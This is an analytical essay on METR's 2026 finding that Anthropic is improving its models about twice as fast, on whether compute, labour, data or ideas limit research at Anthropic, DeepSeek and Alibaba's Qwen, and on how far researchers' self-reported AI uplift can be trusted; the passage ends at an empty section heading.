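From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic, trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was able to compare what researchers said about their work with the company's own data. Staff said that code no longer held back their research, and METR concluded in its assessment, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

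### Eleven weeks of access and a right to redact

METR's team worked for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

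METR called this access unprecedented. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) includes a passage of METR's report that lists figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, scores of unreleased models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The interviews were with "relevant staff", so they don't sample the whole company.

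In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

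Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because a rival could learn a lot from seeing how many chips Anthropic uses for each kind of research. But the same figures would be the best evidence of what limits its researchers. Even the full report might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about it.

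### Almost two years of progress in one

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores would be the better guide. Overall, METR judges that the pace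 is around twice the old one, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. All these scores come from tasks with clear answers, so they are weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at messier work.

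Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's public statements had also been low. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic reported in the public version of its August risk report that AI had produced a substantial speed-up, but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

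The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. As Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted the reasons for the judgement, so outsiders can only check whether the 80% is consistent with other things they know.

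METR thinks that factors other than AI's contribution to research probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. One candidate is reinforcement learning, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives as an example of progress becoming easier to make. Anthropic estimates, in figures published alongside its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If that is roughly right, AI can't have been leading much of the research when progress first sped up, but it could well be why progress has stayed fast.

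### "No longer bottlenecked on code"

One of METR's interviewees, identified only as Researcher A, described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The remark appears in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about Tadepalli's reply to METR. Another said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. A third said "claudification", the spread of Claude through the work, made it possible to try many more experiments at once.

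Researcher A's remark is unusually useful because it compares two periods. The words "now" and "no longer" imply that code used to limit Researcher A's work and that faster coding removed that limit. The remaining limits are similar to compute and taste, which Douglas ranked above engineering at Google in 2024. Either the two teams differed, or coding was a limit for Researcher A that Douglas would have ranked third, after compute and taste.

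A team can be short of both ideas and compute if the shortages affect different stages of research. Otherwise, having too few ideas should leave it with chips to spare. A researcher may have more than enough chips to test ideas on small models but few ideas good enough to deserve a large run. The researcher may then have to wait for the chips to do that run. "Ideas" must mean good ideas, because a colleague who can rattle off ten is not short of ideas in general.

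Trying ten ideas at once helps most when nobody can predict which will work. If 5% of ideas work, the higher of Shazeer's two estimates, a researcher who tries ten has a 40% chance of finding a useful one. At the lower estimate of 2%, the chance is 18%. Ten tests also use ten times as many chip-hours as one, unless the researcher makes them smaller. So the researchers who praise this approach are using extra compute to make up for not knowing which ideas will work, and everyone doing this could be part of why Researcher A is short of compute.

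About fifteen interviews, with only three short remarks on this point, are too few to show what share of Anthropic's researchers would agree. The remarks do show that some staff now feel the limit that Forethought's interviewees predicted in 2024 for a lab with almost unlimited labour. They feel it at a much smaller multiple of labour than those interviewees were asked to imagine.

### A twelvefold uplift

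According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff also say informally that they now get about a twelvefold uplift from internal models. That is far above the average gain of 50% in the company's August 2025 survey, and above the more than twofold uplift that Kwa inferred from the code Anthropic merged in the second quarter of 2026.

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, arrives at about ten by a different method, starting from the overall doubling. Progress also depends on training compute, so if that kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about how much of this AI caused. If labour and experiment compute are weighted equally, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.

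The last step is that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work to find. Growth in staff and compute used to make up for this, but staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra puts today's figure at about ten, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. An uplift of ten is equivalent to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes, including the time they spend reading, talking and thinking.

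The uplift figures of ten and twelve agree only because of Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, an effect nobody has measured at Anthropic. Without that allowance, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, and a third of it comes from bigger training runs, Greenblatt's formula gives an uplift of about 4.7 if AI caused all of the acceleration and about 3.8 if it caused 80%. A twelvefold uplift without the allowance would make overall progress nearly three times as fast as before, slightly above the top of METR's confidence interval.

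Staff may also be overestimating, or thinking mainly of the tasks that AI does best. METR (2026) had already warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff offered little evidence about overall risk. The twelvefold figure is better evidence that researchers feel AI has transformed their work than of how much more research they finish.

### No bottleneck in sight for a year

METR found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. More broadly, according to Lorica, METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the coming year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can see METR's conclusion but not the evidence for it.

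This seems to contradict Researcher A, but a researcher may use "bottleneck" to mean whatever they are waiting for, while METR may use it to mean something that would stop the acceleration from continuing. As in the earlier example of the full queue, faster coding can still speed up a lab's progress while most of its researchers are waiting for chips.

The finding also covers only a year. METR's report persuaded Davidson that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but it only slightly changed his view on compute. He thinks progress has already doubled through extra labour without running into a shortage of chips, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. However, he always thought it more plausible that compute would start to matter somewhat later, and the report doesn't rule that out. Nor does it show what would happen if training runs stopped growing.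 Some new algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case a lab that couldn't build bigger models would run out of new algorithms to find, although Davidson counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as some evidence against this.

Even the strong claim fails only narrowly. Forethought puts the ceiling on algorithmic progress at twice the old pace if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and on METR's central estimate, AI's contribution alone makes algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast. The lower end of METR's interval would put the figure below two. The comparison also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes.

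### Tadepalli's split of the 80%

Tadepalli replied to METR on 28 November. He had earlier shown how uplift from AI could produce enough acceleration without additional chips. In the reply he argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to add chips as well, and that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

His argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, which implies a value for one more chip:

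value of one more chip ∝ (labour ÷ experiment compute)^0.55

If AI makes each researcher K times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, the value of another chip rises by a factor of K^0.55. When K is four, that value slightly more than doubles, because four times as many experiments compete for each slot. If chips still cost the same, the lab should buy more until the value of another chip falls back to its price. That happens when experiment compute has also grown by a factor of K, which restores the old ratio of effective labour to chips.

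Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. By that split, 44 of METR's 80 percentage points come from AI's effect on labour and 36 from the extra chips. METR did not attribute the other 20 points to AI. Tadepalli says the advice to raise compute by K follows from any formula in which doubling both inputs doubles progress. The 55–45 split, however, comes from Greenblatt's weights.

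METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. According to Barlark, Tadepalli points out that growth in research compute could still be the cause, and he explains METR's finding that experiment compute won't be a bottleneck by saying that Anthropic can add more of it.

Whether 44 or 80 is the right number depends partly on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more valuable, then AI caused all 80 points, since without it Anthropic would have had neither the faster researchers nor the chips. The 44 is an estimate of what AI would have achieved if Anthropic had not responded by buying more chips. The 80 is more useful to a forecaster who expects labs to keep buying chips, and the 44 is more useful to a government considering a cap on research compute. Tadepalli says his result favours rules of that kind.

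Anthropic's safety policy has the same ambiguity. Cotra summarises its threshold for dramatic acceleration as a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI automating research, "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, and Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Neither statement makes clear whether progress from chips that a lab buys because of AI should be attributed to AI or to compute.

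### What one more chip costs

The weakest step is the assumption that extra chips always cost the same, which Tadepalli accepts is probably false. A lab can get more experiment compute by buying it, or by taking it from customers and training runs. The first options are the cheapest, and each later one means giving up something more valuable. Amodei also worries that over-ordering could bankrupt Anthropic, a risk that adds to the cost of extra chips and rises with the size of the order.

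If each additional chip costs more as a lab adds compute, the lab buys less, and more of the credit goes to AI. The table applies this to Greenblatt's formula for a lab whose researchers have become four times as productive. The last two columns divide METR's 80 points.

| Cost of one more chip each time research compute doubles | Research compute the lab chooses | AI's share of the joint gain | Points for AI | Points for extra chips |
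|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 times as much | 55% | 44 | 36 |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.0 times | 72% | 57 | 23 |
| 2 times as high | 1.6 times | 78% | 62 | 18 |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5 times | 81% | 64 | 16 |
| 4 times as high | 1.3 times | 85% | 68 | 12 |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI gets 80% of the credit only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The table suggests that this 80% is AI's share of the joint gain from labour and chips. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, AI's share of the whole is only 64% at that cost, and it reaches 80% only if Anthropic added no extra chips.

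Rental prices give a rough idea of the real slope. The price of renting an H100 rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year would have increased it about 1.8 times over those five months. That implies the price rises about 1.5-fold with each doubling of compute, which would give AI 57 points, more than half. The estimate is crude because Anthropic's purchases caused only part of the price increase, a lab with long contracts doesn't pay the current market rate, and the revenue it loses by turning customers away may rise faster than rents. Still, a modest rise in cost is enough to overturn the claim that AI's share is below half.

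Two of Tadepalli's other points lower the number again. The remark about being short of ideas and compute suggests that labour and compute are complements. If they are, faster researchers make each extra chip more valuable than Greenblatt's formula implies, so a lab would buy more chips even at a high price. Tadepalli finds that AI's share then stays under 75%, even if the cost rises fourfold with every doubling.

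METR's figure also depends on the weight given to labour. If that weight were 0.9, AI would keep 72 of the 80 points, and the figure would change little. Tadepalli answers that, by Epoch AI's estimates, staff cost less than research compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight is below one half, and AI would get fewer than 40 points. But part of what labs now call research compute runs AI agents that write code and launch experiments. That part is really labour, and counting it that way would raise labour's weight.

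### Whether experiment compute grew faster than before

Tadepalli's argument shows what Anthropic should have done, but there is little evidence of what it did. Davidson wrote two weeks earlier that "compute growth hasn't accelerated, only labour", but gave no figures. If that is true of experiment compute, AI still accounts for nearly all of the 80 points attributed to it.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures are consistent with steady fourfold annual growth, but they include spending on the chips that serve customers, so they don't show whether the share spent on research rose.

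On Tadepalli's account, if METR's 1.9 is right, AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and compute rose in step with labour, the uplift is about 2.1 and experiment compute would have to be about 2.1 times its old trend. If that trend was also fourfold a year, research chips would have had to grow more than eightfold in the year to October 2026. Anthropic could have managed that by moving chips from other uses, but only if research started with a fairly small share of its chips.

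The same account conflicts with what staff say about themselves. To match a twelvefold uplift, experiment compute would have to reach twelve times its trend level, growing nearly fiftyfold in a year, and algorithms would then improve about twelve times as fast. METR's figures imply that they improved less than two and a half times as fast. Either the real uplift is much smaller than researchers report, or compute lagged far behind it and many of them would be waiting for chips.

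Tadepalli argues against the idea that Anthropic was merely slow to move its chips. For AI to get 80% of the joint gain, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and he would be "shocked" if labs did not think hard about compute allocation every month. OpenAI's leaders review their projects every one or two months, which supports his view of how often labs decide. But a lab that reviews its allocation every month can still run out of chips to move, because it ordered most of its chips years earlier and has promised many to customers.

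METR doesn't seem to have replied publicly in the week after the post. Its team saw how much training compute Anthropic spends on each kind of work, so it may know whether the number of research chips rose above its old trend. Anthropic has proposed that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute. If those figures separate experiments from the training of final models and go back to 2025, outsiders could check Tadepalli's prediction.

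## How the answers differ by team, seniority and lab

Researcher A at Anthropic was short of ideas and compute. Researchers elsewhere give other answers, partly because their teams do different work, they hold different jobs, and their labs have very different numbers of chips. Few have spoken publicly about what limits their own team, so the most useful comparisons come from a single person or company giving several answers.

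### Three answers at one investor meeting

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for training strong models cheaply. In 2026 he took investors' questions in connection with the company's first outside funding round, and notes of the meeting leaked in July. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) quotes minutes in which Liang blames compute for the whole gap with American labs, including in talent and applications.

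Liang gave a different answer when an investor asked about post-training, the work that turns a newly trained model into a useful assistant. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he said DeepSeek lacked expertly labelled data and was adding it as fast as it could, and that more money or chips would not speed this up. Half of the company's core researchers were labelling data. Research on continual learning uses very few chips, he said, and "what it needs is ideas". DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not made any of them work.

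Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote, and The Low Down warns that its translation of an unofficial recording may contain errors. However, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, and his reaction suggests that the notes are largely genuine. If so, they are good evidence that teams face different limits, because the same speaker gave all three answers to the same audience. A founder raising money would also not invent the post-training answer. But Liang had said earlier in the session that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much expert labelling as American labs, which weakens that answer.

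### Pretraining and infrastructure

Pretraining teams train models on enormous collections of text, and many of their results appear only at large scale. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave an example at a Beijing conference on 10 January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He said that around 2023 Qwen couldn't run every pretraining experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested changes on one with 1.8 billion. The smaller model needs about a quarter of the compute to train on the same amount of text, so Qwen could run about four times as many tests, but with a greater risk that the results wouldn't hold for bigger models.

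Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese lab Zhipu, was more worried about returns. He said at the same event that labs might increase their training data from 30 terabytes to 100, but that without a new idea they could spend one or two billion and gain very little.

Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, has stressed both compute and engineering. He told 80,000 Hours that people wrongly doubt that models keep improving as labs put more compute into them. In a later interview, he said that engineering the systems that run training often matters more than breakthroughs in machine learning, according to Summify's automatic summary, *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*. The two remarks are consistent, since a lab benefits from more chips only if it can make them work together.

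Infrastructure teams do that work, so they are short of engineering time almost by definition. Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* to make frontier models train "reliably, efficiently, and at scale". In 2026 Latent Space described frontier AI as increasingly a systems problem, in which scheduling, networking, data pipelines and cluster reliability determine how much a lab gets out of its chips. Its guest, Midha, was building an independent compute grid, so he had a commercial reason to say that buying chips isn't enough.

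DeepSeek offers better evidence, because its engineers have spent a great deal of time on the chips the company can get. On 30 September 2026 it released versions of six of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes this as a trade in which Huawei supplies hardware and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes it useful. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcast host.) DeepSeek's pretraining team could truthfully say it was short of chips while its infrastructure team said it was short of engineers.

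### Post-training needs tasks as well as chips

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can mark, such as a broken program with tests that show whether the model has repaired it. Someone has to build each task and check that the model can't pass the tests without solving it. Tang said that after Zhipu released its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025, users found that it couldn't write a playable version of *Plants vs. Zombies*. Zhipu then collected a large number of programming environments to train on.

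Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, told the same conference that start-ups training coding agents have to buy labelled data from a few suppliers with limited staff, whereas a company with 100,000 employees could collect examples from its own work. This argument also favours Tencent, but it agrees with Liang's account. Douglas described a different shortage in May 2025, when he said labs wanted the right algorithm before they spent heavily on reinforcement learning. By 2026 the algorithm was widely known, and the Chinese labs were trying to get enough data for it.

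These teams don't fit neatly into the categories of compute-bound, engineering-bound and idea-bound. Building a programming task is mostly coding, so coding agents should speed it up. Expert labelling is slower to automate because a specialist has to judge whether an answer is right. A post-training team could therefore have chips, ideas and excellent coding agents and still be waiting for data. Liang expected Chinese labs to largely solve the problem within a year.

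### Two safety teams with opposite shortages

Bricken's interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies how trained models work inside, badly wanted engineers in 2024. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this is because the team's work mixes engineering and science so closely that someone who can do a range of both is often worth more than a specialist. Researchers like that should gain a lot from coding agents, because they do some of the programming for every experiment themselves.

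OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, complained the same year that it couldn't get enough chips. Its published experiments involved training models, which takes more compute than examining already trained ones. That is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two teams also worked for different companies, and the OpenAI team was in a dispute with its management. The comparison rests on only one remark by Bricken, one forum post and the OpenAI team's accounts. All of the dated evidence is from before agents wrote most of the labs' code, so Bricken's answer is the most likely to have changed.

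### One shortage seen from three levels of Alibaba

People at several levels of Alibaba discussed the same shortage in March 2026. On 4 March, about twelve hours after Lin announced his resignation on X, the lab that makes Qwen held an emergency meeting. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports what several attendees said, drawing on the Chinese outlet 36Kr.

Qwen insiders had already told 36Kr that limited computing capacity and infrastructure support had long slowed their work on new models. Researchers know how long their own runs wait, but they can't easily tell whether the company has no chips or has given them to someone else. Owen found in 2024 that engineering remained central for most senior staff, so promotion may not change what a person finds slow, though it does let them see more of the company.

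Team leads see what resources other teams get. At the meeting, staff led by Liu Dayiheng, the head of reinforcement learning, asked management questions, including why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen was short of both chips and staff positions. A lead who argues this way may get more of both, and has little reason to mention experiments that weren't worth running.

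Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, agreed that Qwen had long worked with limited resources and blamed historical factors. He mentioned a broader plan but gave no details. He avoided saying that the cloud business, which earns money from those customers, had come first.

According to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November that changing government policies on computing power might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for building data centres. He also said new export rules made supplies uncertain. An executive buys chips years ahead and can see these problems coming better than a researcher can, but policy is also a convenient explanation for a lower target.

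All three accounts may be true. However, Caixin Global's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) reports that separate units held their own resources and that utilisation was only 50% during the Lunar New Year. If that figure refers to chips, raising it to 75% by pooling them would have given Alibaba 50% more compute without buying any. Wu merged five units under his own leadership on 16 March to centralise resources, so he evidently thought allocation was part of the problem.

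This evidence comes from one company during one crisis, and most of the researchers are anonymous, though a similar pattern appears at American companies. Brockman and Pichai blamed shortages on customer demand, an explanation that also suggests to investors that the products are popular, while the researchers who left Google talked about permission and priorities.

### Labs with a tenth or a hundredth of the chips

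Lin said in January that American labs might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said OpenAI put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) prints a different translation of the same remark, taken from Bloomberg, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

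According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. At the March rental price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, that many chips would cost about $410 million a year. OpenAI was estimated to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, which is 12 to 15 times as much and near the bottom of Lin's range. DeepSeek also has to use the same chips to train its main models and serve customers.

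Google and OpenAI also say they are short of compute, but an extra chip should help a lab with less compute more. By the formula in Tadepalli's argument, a lab with as many researchers as its rival and a twentieth of the experiment compute would gain about five times as much from each extra chip. But Qwen's core team has only slightly more than 100 people, about a fifth of the research staff Chen described at OpenAI. A lab with a fifth of the researchers and a twentieth of the compute would gain only about twice as much. The difference in what labs gain from an extra chip is real, but it is probably smaller than the difference in how many chips they have.

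Labs with few chips also look harder for savings. "We sometimes feel that the rich waste GPUs", Lin said, adding that such labs have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together. DeepSeek's more efficient model designs had already cut the cost of running its models enough to start a price war in China, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a July 2024 interview with Liang.

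A lab that follows others also needs fewer experiments. At Shazeer's success rates, the leader has to test 20 to 50 ideas to find one that works, while a follower can start with that one. Yao said Chinese teams can repeat something quickly and with few chips once somebody has shown it is possible. Yao thought they were less willing to work on problems such as continual learning, where nobody knew whether any method would succeed. This would explain how DeepSeek could, by its own estimate, get comparable results with a twentieth of the compute while trailing by 12 to 18 months. It also means a chip shortage may most hinder research that nobody else has done yet. Liang's claim that continual learning needs few chips seems to conflict with this, though it may hold until someone finds a method worth scaling up.

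The shortage Chinese lab leaders describe has changed. In 2024 Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its problem was "the export control on advanced chips", as quoted in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. In the 2026 minutes he also complained of too little capital. He considered Huawei's newest systems comparable to Nvidia's, and said the main constraint was how many Huawei could make. Huawei had reportedly allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than to larger companies.

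DeepSeek has since moved further towards Huawei. On 3 November a Chinese newspaper, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips (relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). A month later DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Serving a model is easier than training one, so the release doesn't confirm the plan for V5.

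Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design, the company said on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). On the call in which he warned that Alibaba might cut its long-term targets, Wu also told investors that domestic computing power was developing "faster than we expected", according to Yicai's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He expected the pace of model development to become "more controllable" as capacity grows in 2027 and 2028, so Qwen's researchers may have to wait another year or more for the chips they asked about in March.

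## How far the self-reports can be trusted and what follows from them

When a researcher at Qwen says that runs are waiting for chips, there is little reason to doubt them, because they see it every day. It is much harder for them to say how much faster the work would go with twice the chips, or how much a coding agent has already helped, because they have to estimate what would happen under conditions they haven't observed. Many of the most useful self-reports depend on such estimates, and METR has tested how well people make them.

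### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models.

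The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer on average with AI. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with a group of 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, predicting a 38% reduction and 34 economics experts predicting 39%.

These developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They went wrong only in comparing work with AI to work without it. By analogy, a researcher's statement that debugging took most of last week deserves more trust than the same person's estimate of what doubling the team's chips would do.

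The mistake may be partly due to how AI changed the work. Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the lower effort explains the slowdown itself.

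The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code better than any AI could. Becker and colleagues say that developers on new projects or in unfamiliar code may well have gained, and a researcher coding an experiment for the first time is closer to that case. For judging self-reports, the size of the developers' misjudgement is more useful than the slowdown. They felt 1.25 times as fast but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain in August 2025, or 1.5 times their normal speed, and dividing that speed by the same factor leaves no gain. This correction is probably too harsh, though Amodei's estimate for the same period was also far below what staff reported.

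### The tasks that developers held back

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off.

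Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to one hour each. AI saves 34% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 10%.

The developers' refusals are evidence that AI helps, since people gave up paid work to keep using it. But they may also have refused because they enjoy using it. One developer was torn about helping METR because "I really like using AI!" A request for more chips is ambiguous in the same way, because spare chips also let a researcher avoid planning carefully, choosing between experiments or asking a manager.

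Long-running agents made even the timing unreliable. Some developers worked on one task while an agent worked on an unrelated one, and then couldn't say how long the agent's task had taken. Researchers at frontier labs now work this way much of the time, so a lab that asked its staff how they spend their hours would struggle to get an accurate answer.

### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

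From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

The gap arises partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't have done without it. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's output would have taken 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website matters little, the week's work is hardly more valuable than before.

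METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys are estimating how much faster they work, not how much more value they produce. If so, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 should be compared with the threefold speed-up in METR's survey, and their gain in value would be smaller. The staff's informal reports of a twelvefold uplift later in the year may also overstate the gain in value.

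METR's own employees reported the lowest gains in value of any group surveyed. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, which would make their answers the most accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. The highest answers seem to have been too high. Seven people claimed a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

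Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the survey probably attracted people with strong views about AI. METR recommends that labs question managers too, because managers have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar suggestion for measuring the value of extra researchers and chips. But managers also compete for chips, and may be no more neutral about them than researchers are.

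### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

An employer's questions can also shape the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, partly because the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

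METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey on several grounds. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at zero. The survey also opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

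Five of the sixteen at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't contact the eleven whose answers supported its conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic also counted as a "no" one person who had never directly answered the question, which METR expected it to correct. METR saw no sign of heavy pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

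Surveys about chips could go wrong in the same way. If the managers who allocate compute ask their staff whether they have enough, the staff know their answers might affect how much they get. If a manager then questions only the teams that ask for more, the reported shortage will shrink.

### What eight times as much code implies

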